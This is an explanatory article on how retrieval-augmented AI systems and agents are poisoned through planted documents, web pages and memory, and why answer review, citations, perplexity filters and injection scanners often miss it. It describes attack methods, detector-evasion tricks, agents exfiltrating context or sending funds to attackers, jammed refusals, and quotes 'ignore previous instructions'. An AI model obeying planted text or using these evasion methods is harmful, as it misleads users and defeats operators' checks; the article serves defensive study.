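# Why Retrieval Abuse Is Hard to Detect: Outputs, Signatures and Logs

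## How retrieved text reaches an answer and how it is abused

Retrieval abuse occurs when someone who controls text that an AI system fetches uses it to steer the system's answers or actions. Many systems fetch text because a language model's own knowledge stops at its training data. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component looks up documents when a question arrives and passes them to the model along with the question. The model can then answer from a company's internal files or this morning's news without retraining. But anyone who can edit the retrieved files or web pages can write part of what the model reads, and the person asking usually never sees that part.

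Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions from the company's own documents. A customer asks how long she has to return a product. The official policy page says 30 days, but an attacker has added a page to the same collection that says 90. If the assistant answers "90 days", the attack has succeeded, even though every part of the software worked as designed.

### From document to answer

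Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document in its collection (the corpus) into passages and indexes them. In the hosted service described in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, passages are 800 tokens long by default (a token is a word or part of one), and each overlaps the next by 400 tokens, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage normally appears whole in the next. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

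When the customer's question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too. The retriever compares that vector with the vector of every passage:

score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

The retriever uses encoders f and g, often the same encoder, to turn the question Q and each passage T into vectors. It then scores each passage with Sim, a measure of how close the two vectors are, usually the cosine of the angle between them. It keeps the k passages with the highest scores, called the "top-k". OpenAI's service returns up to ten by default, and many attack experiments use five. The system adds these passages to the developer's instructions and the customer's question to form the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers.

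The score measures how similar a text is in meaning to the query. In OpenAI's example, the query "When did we go to the moon?" has a similarity of 65% with a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, though the two share no words. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares several words with the query but scores only 28%. If the 30-day page and the 90-day page differed only in that number, their scores for the returns question would be almost identical. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a page or whether it is true.

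Commercial systems add steps to this process. According to OpenAI's *file search* documentation, the tool rewrites the user's question, breaks a complex question into several searches, runs a keyword search alongside the semantic one and reranks the results before passing them to the model. The retriever may therefore receive a different query from the one the customer typed. OpenAI also says that search results can include text from a deleted file for a short time, so a company that deletes the 90-day page might still see it in results briefly.

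### Web pages, tools and memory

Retrieved text can come from sources other than a company's document store. With web search, the corpus is whatever the search engine has indexed, and anyone with a website can add to it.

Agents take in retrieved text from still more sources. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by reading email or running code. In the usual loop, described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the model picks a tool, the software runs it and appends the result to the context, and the model chooses the next step. The loop repeats until the model determines that the task is finished. Every result is retrieved text. An email, for example, has a sender field that the mail service filled in and a body that a stranger may have written, and the model receives both as one stretch of characters.

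Many agents also keep notes from earlier sessions and look them up later. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, demonstrated the danger on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that can trade cryptocurrency. An attacker left text in a conversation on Discord, and the agent stored it. When a different user asked for a transfer on another platform, X, the agent retrieved the stored text and sent the money to the attacker's address. (Such delays between planting and harm also make memory awkward to log.)

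The same paper introduced the term "context manipulation", which is broader than retrieval abuse. Patlan and colleagues write an agent's context as c = (p, d, k, h), where p is the user's prompt, d external data, k fixed background knowledge and h the stored history, and they count tampering with p, d or h as context manipulation. Retrieval abuse covers tampering with d, and with h when the system looks up old notes, but excludes malicious prompts typed by the user. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on web-browsing agents, added a fifth component, the agent's saved plan for its current task.

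### Two conditions for a planted passage

A planted passage has to meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) was the first to formalise for attacks of this kind. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks among the top k for the target question, so a single planted passage must outscore the k-th best genuine one. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when the planted passage is the only one it receives. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a passage that produces this answer by itself is also more likely to produce it alongside other passages. Neither condition implies the other. For example, a page that only repeated the customer's question would score very well but contain nothing about 90 days.

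Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones and got the answer they wanted for 97% of target questions on Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries. They could not read the corpus or query the model. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) reran the original planted texts on the full corpus and measured 79% without defences. They attributed the drop to a different retriever and different models. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured 62% for the same method on Natural Questions. The success rate of RAG poisoning varies with the set-up, but all three figures are high enough to worry an operator.

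Many earlier studies of hidden commands skipped the first condition by putting the malicious text directly into the context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested it on 11 public corpora, on subjects from finance to medicine. They took 100 ordinary questions per corpus, planted one item for each and checked whether it reached the top five results. Without special preparation, the planted text never reached the top five on any corpus. After they added a short fragment, optimised to pull the item's vector towards the question, it did so nearly every time on most of the corpora, and typically in more than 80% of cases on harder ones such as MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. The optimisation cost as little as $0.21 per question.

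The "never" applies to text that has no topic in common with the questions, like the command planted in that test, which was to answer "Yes" whatever the question. A false returns policy already resembles questions about returns, so it starts with much of the similarity that Chang and colleagues had to create, and its author may not need to optimise it.

The "nearly every time" result also has limits. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding-based retrieval, without the keyword search and reranking that products such as OpenAI's include, and they list this as a limitation. A fragment tuned to one embedding model often worked less well on an unrelated one.

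Chang and colleagues found that the attack's success depended little on corpus size and much more on competition from genuine passages, which they measured as the similarity between the question and the fifth-best genuine passage. On MS MARCO, that similarity averaged 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. On a small medical corpus it averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. Zhang and colleagues found a related effect on final answers. When they added more correct texts to each corpus, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% on Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. The strongest attack in their comparison still reached 50% on the enlarged Natural Questions corpus.

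Events on the open web fit this pattern. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. No other page covered the subject. Futurism reported that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, described a study in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools picked it up within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics were mostly not picked up. Defenders do better on subjects with plenty of coverage. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that when NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots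 on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them. The AI summaries above search results did worse. A company's returns policy is more like the hot-dog claim than these widely covered narratives, since perhaps one or two genuine pages in the corpus address it.

A planted message can be retrieved without the model acting on it. In one of Chang and colleagues' email experiments, the planted message ranked in the top five every time, but a single agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the malicious code in only 2% to 4% of trials. When several agents using the same model divided the work, the code ran in up to 80% of trials. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent executing the code treated it as safe because it came from another agent, and did not receive the email itself.

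Agents are also more likely to follow injected instructions in some types of file than in others. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.4 followed unsafe instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in a project's documentation files as when they were in its code or data files. When an attempt failed, the agents mostly ignored the instruction rather than openly refusing it, so an operator would see few refusals that point to failed attempts.

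### What the planted text does

*Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), groups these attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage accuracy, fairness or privacy. For detection, it is more useful to group them by what the planted text does to the model, because that determines what there is to find in the text.

**The page contains a command**, such as to ignore the other documents and answer "90 days", and the model follows it instead of treating it as data. This is the most common form of indirect prompt injection, an attack delivered through content that the model reads.

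**The page states a falsehood.** It reads like any other policy page but wrongly gives the return period as 90 days. Researchers call this knowledge poisoning. The page contains no instructions to the model, and a person who didn't know the real policy would have no reason to doubt it.

**It imitates trusted data.** The planted text passes for something the system itself produced, such as a sender's name or a tool's result. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. For example, a product review might contain text that the model reads as a separate entry from the policy team. The non-profit organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI includes a variant called *False RAG Entry Injection*, in which text inside an ordinary record looks to the model like another retrieved document, possibly with its own title, author and date. Choi and colleagues point out that under data injection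 the agent continues the user's task using the attacker's data, and that defences against commands often miss it. A hidden command, by contrast, makes the agent abandon the user's task for the attacker's.

**Retrieved text can block a useful answer.** The customer asks about returns, and the assistant replies that it lacks the information, even though the 30-day page is in its context. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this jamming and shows that a single document can make the model refuse on grounds of missing information, safety or the risk of misleading the user. A business owner might use jamming to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary.

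These categories overlap. Shafran and colleagues built only some of their blocking documents around an explicit command. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Choi and colleagues class data injection as a type of indirect prompt injection, Shafran and colleagues class all RAG poisoning that way, and Tran and colleagues treat corpus poisoning and prompt injection as separate. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry covers false information, hidden commands and false entries together. A detection rate for "prompt injection" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these the testers included.

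### Where a defender can look

In the returns example, the company could look for signs of the attack in three places. The first is the answer the customer receives, "90 days". The second is the retrieved text, which the company can scan when a page enters the corpus or when the retriever selects it. The third is the log, where the software records each request, for instance that a search ran at 10:42 and returned five passages.

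Any method that inspects one of these can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on something harmless, such as the genuine 30-day page, and a false negative is a failure to flag something planted, such as the 90-day page. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the method flags, and the false negative rate is the share of planted items that it misses. Making a detector stricter usually lowers the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate.

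Because planted passages are so rare, even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. A scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages would flag about 26,800 of them in the corpus that Zou and colleagues used, compared with only five planted passages for any one target question.

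## Why the answers look normal

An assistant that tells the customer she has 90 days is working as its developers intended. It found pages about returns and gave a clear answer based on them. Developers generally want models to rely on retrieved text over what they learned in training. An attacker who plants a passage exploits this, so a successful attack produces no error message and often no odd wording.

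### False answers can pass a groundedness check

Many operators test answers automatically for groundedness, the degree to which the retrieved passages support the answer's claims. A typical check splits the answer into separate claims. A second model judges whether the passages support each claim, and the score is the share that pass:

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the assistant answers, "You can return the product within 90 days. Bring your receipt." The planted page supports the 90 days and the genuine page mentions the receipt, so the score is 2 out of 2. If the assistant also said that return shipping is free, and no page mentioned shipping, the score would fall to 2 out of 3 and the operator might see a warning.

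Groundedness checks are meant to catch claims the model invented, such as free shipping that no passage mentions. They compare the answer with the retrieved passages, not with the company's actual policy, so they can't catch a falsehood that a passage contains. Similarly, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the cited document is itself wrong.

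The check would even mark the true answer, "30 days", as unsupported if the retriever returned only the planted page and the model answered from something it had learned in training.

An operator could also test whether the passages contradict each other, which would catch the attack when both the 30-day page and the 90-day page reach the model. But the test would also flag the pages of a company that gives 30 days for electronics and 90 for clothes, unless the judging model read both carefully. The genuine page may also be missing from the results, leaving nothing to contradict the planted passages. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, enough to fill every place in a top five.

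### Attacks that affect only a few questions

Reviewers can read the answers, but their chance of finding a manipulated one depends on how many manipulated answers there are. Most planted passages affect only questions close to their own subject. Some attackers narrow the effect further by tying it to a trigger, a word or phrase that must appear for the passage to work.

An early example is *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024), which optimised a single passage so that its vector lay close to questions containing a chosen trigger word, such as "iphone", and far from the same questions without it. The retriever was meant to return the passage for every question containing that word and no others. In tests on four open models, with 25 questions per trigger, the passage instructed the model to say it didn't know. Depending on the model and trigger, the refusal rate was 7–57% without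 the attack and 67–100% with it. A tester who never used the trigger word would have had little chance of noticing the attack.

In an independent test, Zhang and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for Phantom on all five of their standard question sets, because the retriever did not return the planted passages. AgentPoison, another trigger attack from 2024, reached 99% on Natural Questions in the same comparison. But its attacker needs to know the corpus's contents and the retriever's parameters, and the rate fell to 5% once the corpus held more correct texts.

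Later attacks put the trigger elsewhere. Tran and colleagues describe two from 2025, AIP and BiasRAG. In AIP, the trigger is a rare but natural phrase inside an instruction prompt. In BiasRAG, the attacker tampers with the retriever's training so that certain questions retrieve biased material. A reviewer would need to try the right phrase to see either attack.

Simple arithmetic shows how little a small audit can establish about such attacks. If a share p of answers is affected and a reviewer reads n answers chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one affected answer is

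P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one answer in 5,000 is affected, a reviewer who reads 200 answers has about a 4% chance of seeing at least one affected answer (1 − 0.9998^200). To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer needs to read roughly 15,000 answers (ln(0.05) / ln(0.9998)).

If a sample of 200 answers contains no manipulated ones, the true rate of manipulation is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. But a service that answers 100,000 questions a day could stay under that limit and still give more than a thousand manipulated answers daily.

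The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises a bad answer on sight. Someone who doesn't know the returns policy will read "90 days" and move on. If reviewers recognise only half of the affected answers they read, the figure rises from 15,000 to 30,000.

Choosing answers by subject helps far more than reading faster. Suppose returns questions make up 1% of traffic and one in 50 of the answers to them is wrong, which is still one in 5,000 overall. A reviewer who reads only answers about returns then needs to read about 150 for a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. The difficulty is knowing which subject to pick. For the same reason, an operator's scheduled test questions detect only attacks on the subjects they cover.

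### Refusals that look like ordinary caution

Jamming stops a system from answering, so reviewers have no false statement to find. Shafran and colleagues call the planted text a blocker document, and they optimised one for each question against six open models. They counted only questions that the system had answered before the blocker was added. Between 28% and 73% of those questions then went unanswered, depending on the model, corpus, embedding model and type of refusal.

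The evidence on stronger models is thin. Shafran and colleagues optimised blockers directly against three commercial models from 2024. Out of ten questions per model, they jammed three on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they tried blockers made for the small open models on eight larger or commercial ones, 0% to 13% worked. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of blocker on Natural Questions and jammed 59% to 87% of questions, but only 1% to 5% after they added more correct texts to the corpus.

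Counting refusals is an unreliable way to catch jamming, because models also refuse when nobody is attacking them. In Chaudhari and colleagues' tests, Google's small Gemma-2B model declined about half of the questions before the researchers planted anything, while Llama 3 declined between 7% and 19%. An operator can't interpret a rise in refusals without knowing the normal rate for that model and that kind of question, and a blocker aimed at one question would hardly change the total.

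Refusals also vary widely in wording. When Shafran and colleagues jammed a question about how many seasons the television series *Goliath* has, Llama 2 explained at length that its context covered the show's production and release but not the number of seasons, and then apologised. This response scored 0.34 for similarity in meaning to the stock refusal they had optimised for, and 0.78 for similarity to the real answer. A monitor that looks for text resembling a standard refusal would probably have missed it. The researchers had to count refusals using another language model and a search for the words "I don't know".

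More cautious models may be easier to jam. Of the three 7-billion-parameter models that Shafran and colleagues ranked, Llama 2 was the most vulnerable, though a benchmark rated it the most trustworthy. They suggest that such benchmarks partly reward reluctance to answer, which blockers exploit. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the explanation is plausible.

Shafran and colleagues argue that refusals, unlike false answers, can't be fact-checked. That is true for someone who sees only the answer, but a reviewer who also has the retrieved passages can see that they included the 30-day page, so the assistant had the information it needed. A refusal on safety grounds is harder to dispute because it doesn't depend on information being missing.

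### What displayed citations reveal

The links that many assistants show next to their answers may not show where those answers came from. Wallat and colleagues distinguish between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the document was among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that supports the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The citation would be correct but not faithful, and the reader would see the same answer and link as if the model had used the document.

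They looked for it in Command R+, a model Cohere trained specifically for RAG. They collected its cited answers to questions from Natural Questions, with five passages per question, and picked out short cited phrases, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". Then they pasted each phrase into a different document, without any facts around it, and asked the question again. If the model cited only documents it had drawn on, the pasted phrase should have made no difference.

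The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The model cited documents that the researchers had doctored at a rate of 57%, but it is not absurd to cite a relevant document that now contains the right phrase. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and assumed the pasted phrase did not change how it reached its answer. Still, the gap between 12% and 57% suggests that a matching phrase in a document on the right subject is often enough for the model to cite it.

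In retrieval abuse, the worrying case is an answer that comes from a planted page but cites the genuine returns page. Wallat and colleagues didn't test this, but if matching words can attract a citation, a genuine page that mentions returns, receipts and refunds could easily be cited for an answer that came from somewhere else. This also limits how much stored citations can help a later investigation.

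Even a faithful citation may do little to help the customer. If the assistant cites the planted page and she opens it, the page says 90 days. Most people don't open the cited page. Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist behind the hot-dog article, told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that Google now sends as much as 70% less traffic to other sites for certain kinds of search, because people read the AI summary and stop.

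Displaying sources can also help an attacker. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The RAG Paradox* that a system that shows its sources to earn trust also reveals which sites it draws on and how the text it selects is phrased. An attacker doesn't need access to the retriever, only the ability to ask questions and post on those sites. Because users can read the cited page, the planted text has to look credible to people as well as rank highly, and the researchers designed their documents to do both. They report that these documents read naturally and significantly degraded the systems they tested, offline and online. Hiding the sources would deny attackers this information, but it would also stop users from checking answers against them.

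### Ordinary errors that look the same

Even a reviewer who notices the answer "90 days" and knows it is wrong can't tell from the answer that anyone attacked the system. The company may have offered 90 days until last year and left the old page in the corpus. Or the model may have made the number up, perhaps because many other shops offer 90 days. A groundedness check helps identify an invented number, since no passage supports it, but it doesn't distinguish an outdated page from a planted one.

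A third innocent explanation is a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. The model then answers from whatever the search still returns.

Germain's hoax worked because he deliberately filled a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted that Google's record of searches for his topic is a flat line, so he had no competition. He put the article on a personal website with little traffic and mixed real reporters, who had given permission, with invented ones. A second hoax, about traffic officers who are good at hula-hooping, also worked. When his interviewer searched for it, Google's AI Overview described the feats of officers who do not exist.

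Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put herself first in a later contest, but the AI tool she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. He thinks his claim carried more weight because other pages now repeated it, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, debunking a planted claim can raise it in a retriever's ranking, since the debunking covers the same subject in much the same words.

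Abuse is also hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing. Germain cited a study of searches for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. Some of those companies may have written the post to influence chatbots and others for human readers, but the answer would look the same either way.

The same ambiguity underlies a long dispute over Russian propaganda. Pravda is a pro-Kremlin network of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing original. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.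 They concluded that the network deliberately targets the text that chatbots retrieve. Their evidence of intent includes the network's output of 3.6 million articles in 2024 and a talk in which the Moscow-based propagandist John Mark Dougan told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed. They put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries, repeating them to allow for randomness, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Almost all of those links came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers argued that if the network had "groomed" the models, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of question. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing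 its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

That argument works better against grooming through training data than through search results. Alyukov and colleagues mostly have in mind false claims in a model's training data, which could well affect answers on many subjects. Sadeghi and Blachez were also concerned with retrieval. A network that seeds search results would succeed mainly where it has little competition, so it would produce the same pattern as a data void. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but they point out that Pravda translates everything in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it, and doesn't concentrate on neglected topics. This is fair evidence against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids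 without targeting them.

Later audits have not settled the matter, partly because they asked different questions:

- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each. GDI holds that adversaries can create such voids as well as exploit them.
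- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about that year's Latvian election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the vote, and the researchers attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.
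- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, especially on general questions about Ukraine. They blamed the earlier, higher figures mainly on small samples.

These results are compatible because audits will find high rates when their questions cover neglected subjects and low rates when they use the questions most people ask. An answer can also cite a source without endorsing it. Of the 34 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links, only four used them to support a false claim.

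The evidence favours the view that somebody produces the false pages on purpose and that they reach answers mostly where reliable pages are missing. An operator who sees only the answers can't tell how much each factor contributed. She would also need to know who published the retrieved pages, when they were published, and what else the retriever could have returned.

### What reviewing answers does catch

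Comparing answers with a trusted reference works well where one exists. If the company keeps its return periods in a product database, a program can compare the number of days in each answer with the record. An answer of "90 days" then fails the check, even if the retrieved text fully supports it. The check also catches wrong answers caused by outdated pages or hallucination, so the operator can give the customer the right number without first working out what went wrong.

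Chaudhari and colleagues point out that ground truth for checking answers is usually not readily available. A company with a reliable, structured record of everything customers ask about could have its assistant answer from that record. Comparing answers with ground truth is therefore most useful for a short list of facts where a mistake is expensive, such as prices, deadlines, bank details and support telephone numbers.

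Some attacks are also easy to notice from the answers. In another Phantom experiment, the planted passage contained instructions to write negatively about a brand or a celebrity and to start with "I HATE" and the name. This worked on 80% to 96% of questions, and anyone reading the answers would have noticed. The researchers also got one model to produce insults in 52% of trials, which a filter for abusive language should catch. But an attacker who wanted to damage a brand without being noticed could ask for a lukewarm review instead.

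Unexpected actions are a better signal, because an operator can compare what an agent did with what the user asked for. Chaudhari and colleagues gave Llama 3 access to an email function and planted a passage containing an instruction to send the model's context to an outside address. The model called the function in 64% of trials, although no user had asked it to send an email. Requiring the user's approval for every outgoing message would have stopped these emails if the user had read them before approving.

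The signal is weaker when the attacker changes only a detail of something the user did request. In Patlan and colleagues' ElizaOS attack, the user had requested the transfer and only the address was wrong, so a monitor looking for unrequested transfers would have found nothing. It would have needed a separate record of the intended address to catch the theft.

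## Why text scanners miss planted passages

A scanner can remove suspicious passages before the model receives them, so a company can look for planted text before it causes a wrong answer. Scanners look for injection signatures, which are text features that are common in planted passages and rare in ordinary ones. The usual signatures are commands addressed to the model, invisible characters, improbable wording and copies of users' questions. Checking for all four catches some attacks, but the false returns page can work without any of them.

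### Commands and hidden characters

The simplest command scanner searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A more flexible one is a classifier, a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Choi and colleagues, who introduced agent data injection, ran Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifier on 935 attempts to slip commands to an agent. It flagged 326, or 35%.

An operator can also have a larger language model judge each passage. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a safety model from OpenAI to filter the passages that reached Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model answering questions from HotpotQA. Compared with a very lenient filter that probably removed almost nothing, the safety model cut the success rate of a hidden-command attack by about half, from 64% to 31%. It had much less effect on attacks that plant falsehoods. The success rate of PoisonedRAG,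 which plants false statements, fell from 65% to 60%, and that of CorruptRAG, which presents a false answer as newly updated information, fell from 86% to 71%.

Command scanners also raise false alarms, because legitimate documents contain commands too. A returns page might tell customers to disregard an earlier email, and a security guide might quote an attack word for word.

Hidden text is text that the model receives but a person looking at the page doesn't notice, such as white letters on a white background or characters with no width. Choi and colleagues mention a related study in which researchers hid invented work experience in résumés to sway an AI system that screened applicants. A scanner can catch hidden text by comparing the file's contents with what appears on the screen. Some hidden text is legitimate, such as image descriptions for blind readers and the zero-width characters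 used in Persian spelling, but software can easily delete much of the rest.

Removing invisible content does not stop attacks that use visible text. Choi and colleagues attacked web agents that convert each page into a summary for the model, a step that normally strips out invisible content. They put their text in an ordinary, visible product review, and the attack worked on three of the four agents they tried.

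### Improbable wording

Some attackers use software that swaps words in a passage again and again until it ranks higher or has the desired effect on the model. The result is often gibberish, which a scanner can detect by measuring perplexity:

PPL(d) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of tokens in the passage d, and the sum runs over all of them. P is the probability that a language model assigns to each token wᵢ given the tokens before it. Most of these studies use GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than predictable prose, so a filter removes passages whose perplexity is above some threshold.

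Perplexity filters work well against some attacks. Shafran and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 15.93 for ordinary retrieved documents and 290.64 for their jamming documents. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* reports that even a trivial perplexity filter can reach an AUC of at least 0.9 on the passages that earlier attacks planted. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. Perplexity filters can also catch clumsy human writing. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack that makes a model refuse by planting text that sets off its safety rules. The attack had trouble getting past a perplexity filter, probably because the planted text was made of hand-written fragments joined together.

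A perplexity filter fails when a language model writes the planted text. In *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), the perplexities of planted and clean documents overlapped heavily, and PoisonedRAG's text showed almost no shift. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested the passages released with PoisonedRAG. With a threshold meant to flag about 1% of clean passages, a GPT-2 filter missed every planted one. When they loosened the threshold to allow 5% false alarms, it still missed 81%.

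The same filter missed only 6% of planted passages in a medical corpus. Kumar and Sahaym generated those passages themselves from a template, and they attribute the lower miss rate to the corpus and how the text was written. A detection rate for "PoisonedRAG" therefore depends heavily on which version of its text the testers used.

### SilentRetrieval

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, made low perplexity one of the attack's goals. The planted passages averaged a perplexity of 32.4 on Natural Questions, compared with 28.4 for benign ones. Benign passages vary so much (their standard deviation was 12.7) that a gap of 4 is little help in judging any single passage.

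Qian then checked the planted passages with a separately built filter that flagged anything above 50, and it caught 8.7% of them. Because 50 is close to the 95th percentile of the benign passages, the filter would also flag nearly 5% of genuine text. An operator would therefore learn very little from a flag. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught 14.2%. The best of the four detectors, a simplified version of a published filter, caught 34.2%.

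One planted passage per question reached the top ten results for 84.6% of questions, and Llama 2's output supported the false answer for 57.5%. The attacker needs detailed access to a retriever, but not necessarily the victim's. Passages that Qian built for one retriever reached the top ten on five others an average of 64.7% of the time.

Qian also tested whether people would notice planted passages. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated 600 documents, 150 of each kind, for suspiciousness. A document counted as flagged if its combined rating was at least 4 out of 5.

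| Documents | Average perplexity | Flagged by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 28.4 | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 32.4 | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, as rebuilt by Qian | 412.6 | 56.7% |
| An older attack that ignores fluency | 847.2 | 83.3% |

Annotators flagged 14.7% of the planted documents (about 22) and 7.3% of the benign ones (about 11). The difference has a p-value of about 0.064, meaning that if people flagged both kinds equally often, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 6% of such studies. This narrowly misses the usual 5% standard, but it doesn't show that people can't tell planted documents from benign ones. Qian acknowledges that a larger sample might confirm the difference.

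The comparison with PoisonedRAG is weaker than it looks. Qian's rebuilt version has a perplexity of 412.6, whereas the passages released with PoisonedRAG all fell below Kumar and Sahaym's threshold. Qian's version also took 12 minutes per document, which suggests that the text was optimised word by word rather than simply written by a language model. If so, the 56.7% applies to a clumsier variant, and people might flag the fluent original far less often.

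The annotators also judged only whether a passage seemed factual, not whether its claim was true, so the study doesn't show how well people who know the subject would do.

### Copied questions

The easiest way to make a planted passage rank highly is to include the target question. PoisonedRAG's released code does this for every passage. A scanner can therefore look for passages that repeat the user's question almost word for word.

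Jung and colleagues built such a detector, which removes a passage if any stretch of it is more than 80% similar to the question. It kept the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a hidden-command attack below 12% on three question sets and three open models. When there was no attack, it lowered the share of correct answers by at most 3.3 percentage points.

False alarms could be more frequent for a company whose help pages list common questions and answers, because those pages legitimately repeat customers' questions. Kumar and Sahaym found that a detector based almost entirely on overlap between passages and questions wrongly flagged 30% of clean passages in a financial corpus, compared with 2.5% in a general one.

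An attacker can also leave the question out of the passage. Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question from PoisonedRAG's released passages, and the retriever still returned 93% of them for their target questions, although the corpus was small, at about 24,000 documents. RAGuard, a filter that measures perplexity and similarity to the question, missed 19% of the planted passages before the deletion and 76% afterwards. The perplexity filter still missed all of them. The trimmed passages therefore had neither a copied question nor unusual wording.

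Many published detection rates are in doubt because the planted passages used in the tests were easy to spot. Of 21 evaluations of defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, at least eight used planted passages that contained the target question. Another five used passages that stood out by length or repetition. In one, every clean passage was 100 words long and the planted ones ran from 119 to 162, so counting words separated them almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.999). Twelve of the 21 didn't report the false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice.

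A detector can also have a high AUC and still miss most planted passages if its threshold is wrong for the attack. Kumar and Sahaym trained a detector that caught every planted passage in the medical corpus. When they padded the passages to normal length with shuffled words, it missed 98.6% of them. The AUC was still 0.953, so the detector still tended to score planted passages as more suspicious than clean ones, but nearly all the planted passages' scores had dropped below the threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false alarms would have cut the miss rate to 32%, but an operator can't choose the right threshold for an attack she hasn't seen.

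Jung and colleagues' CamoDocs attack doesn't copy the question. On HotpotQA, with ten planted passages per question, its success rate across seven defences averaged 61.80% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.09% against Claude Haiku 4.5. It averaged only 25% to 35% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO against open models.

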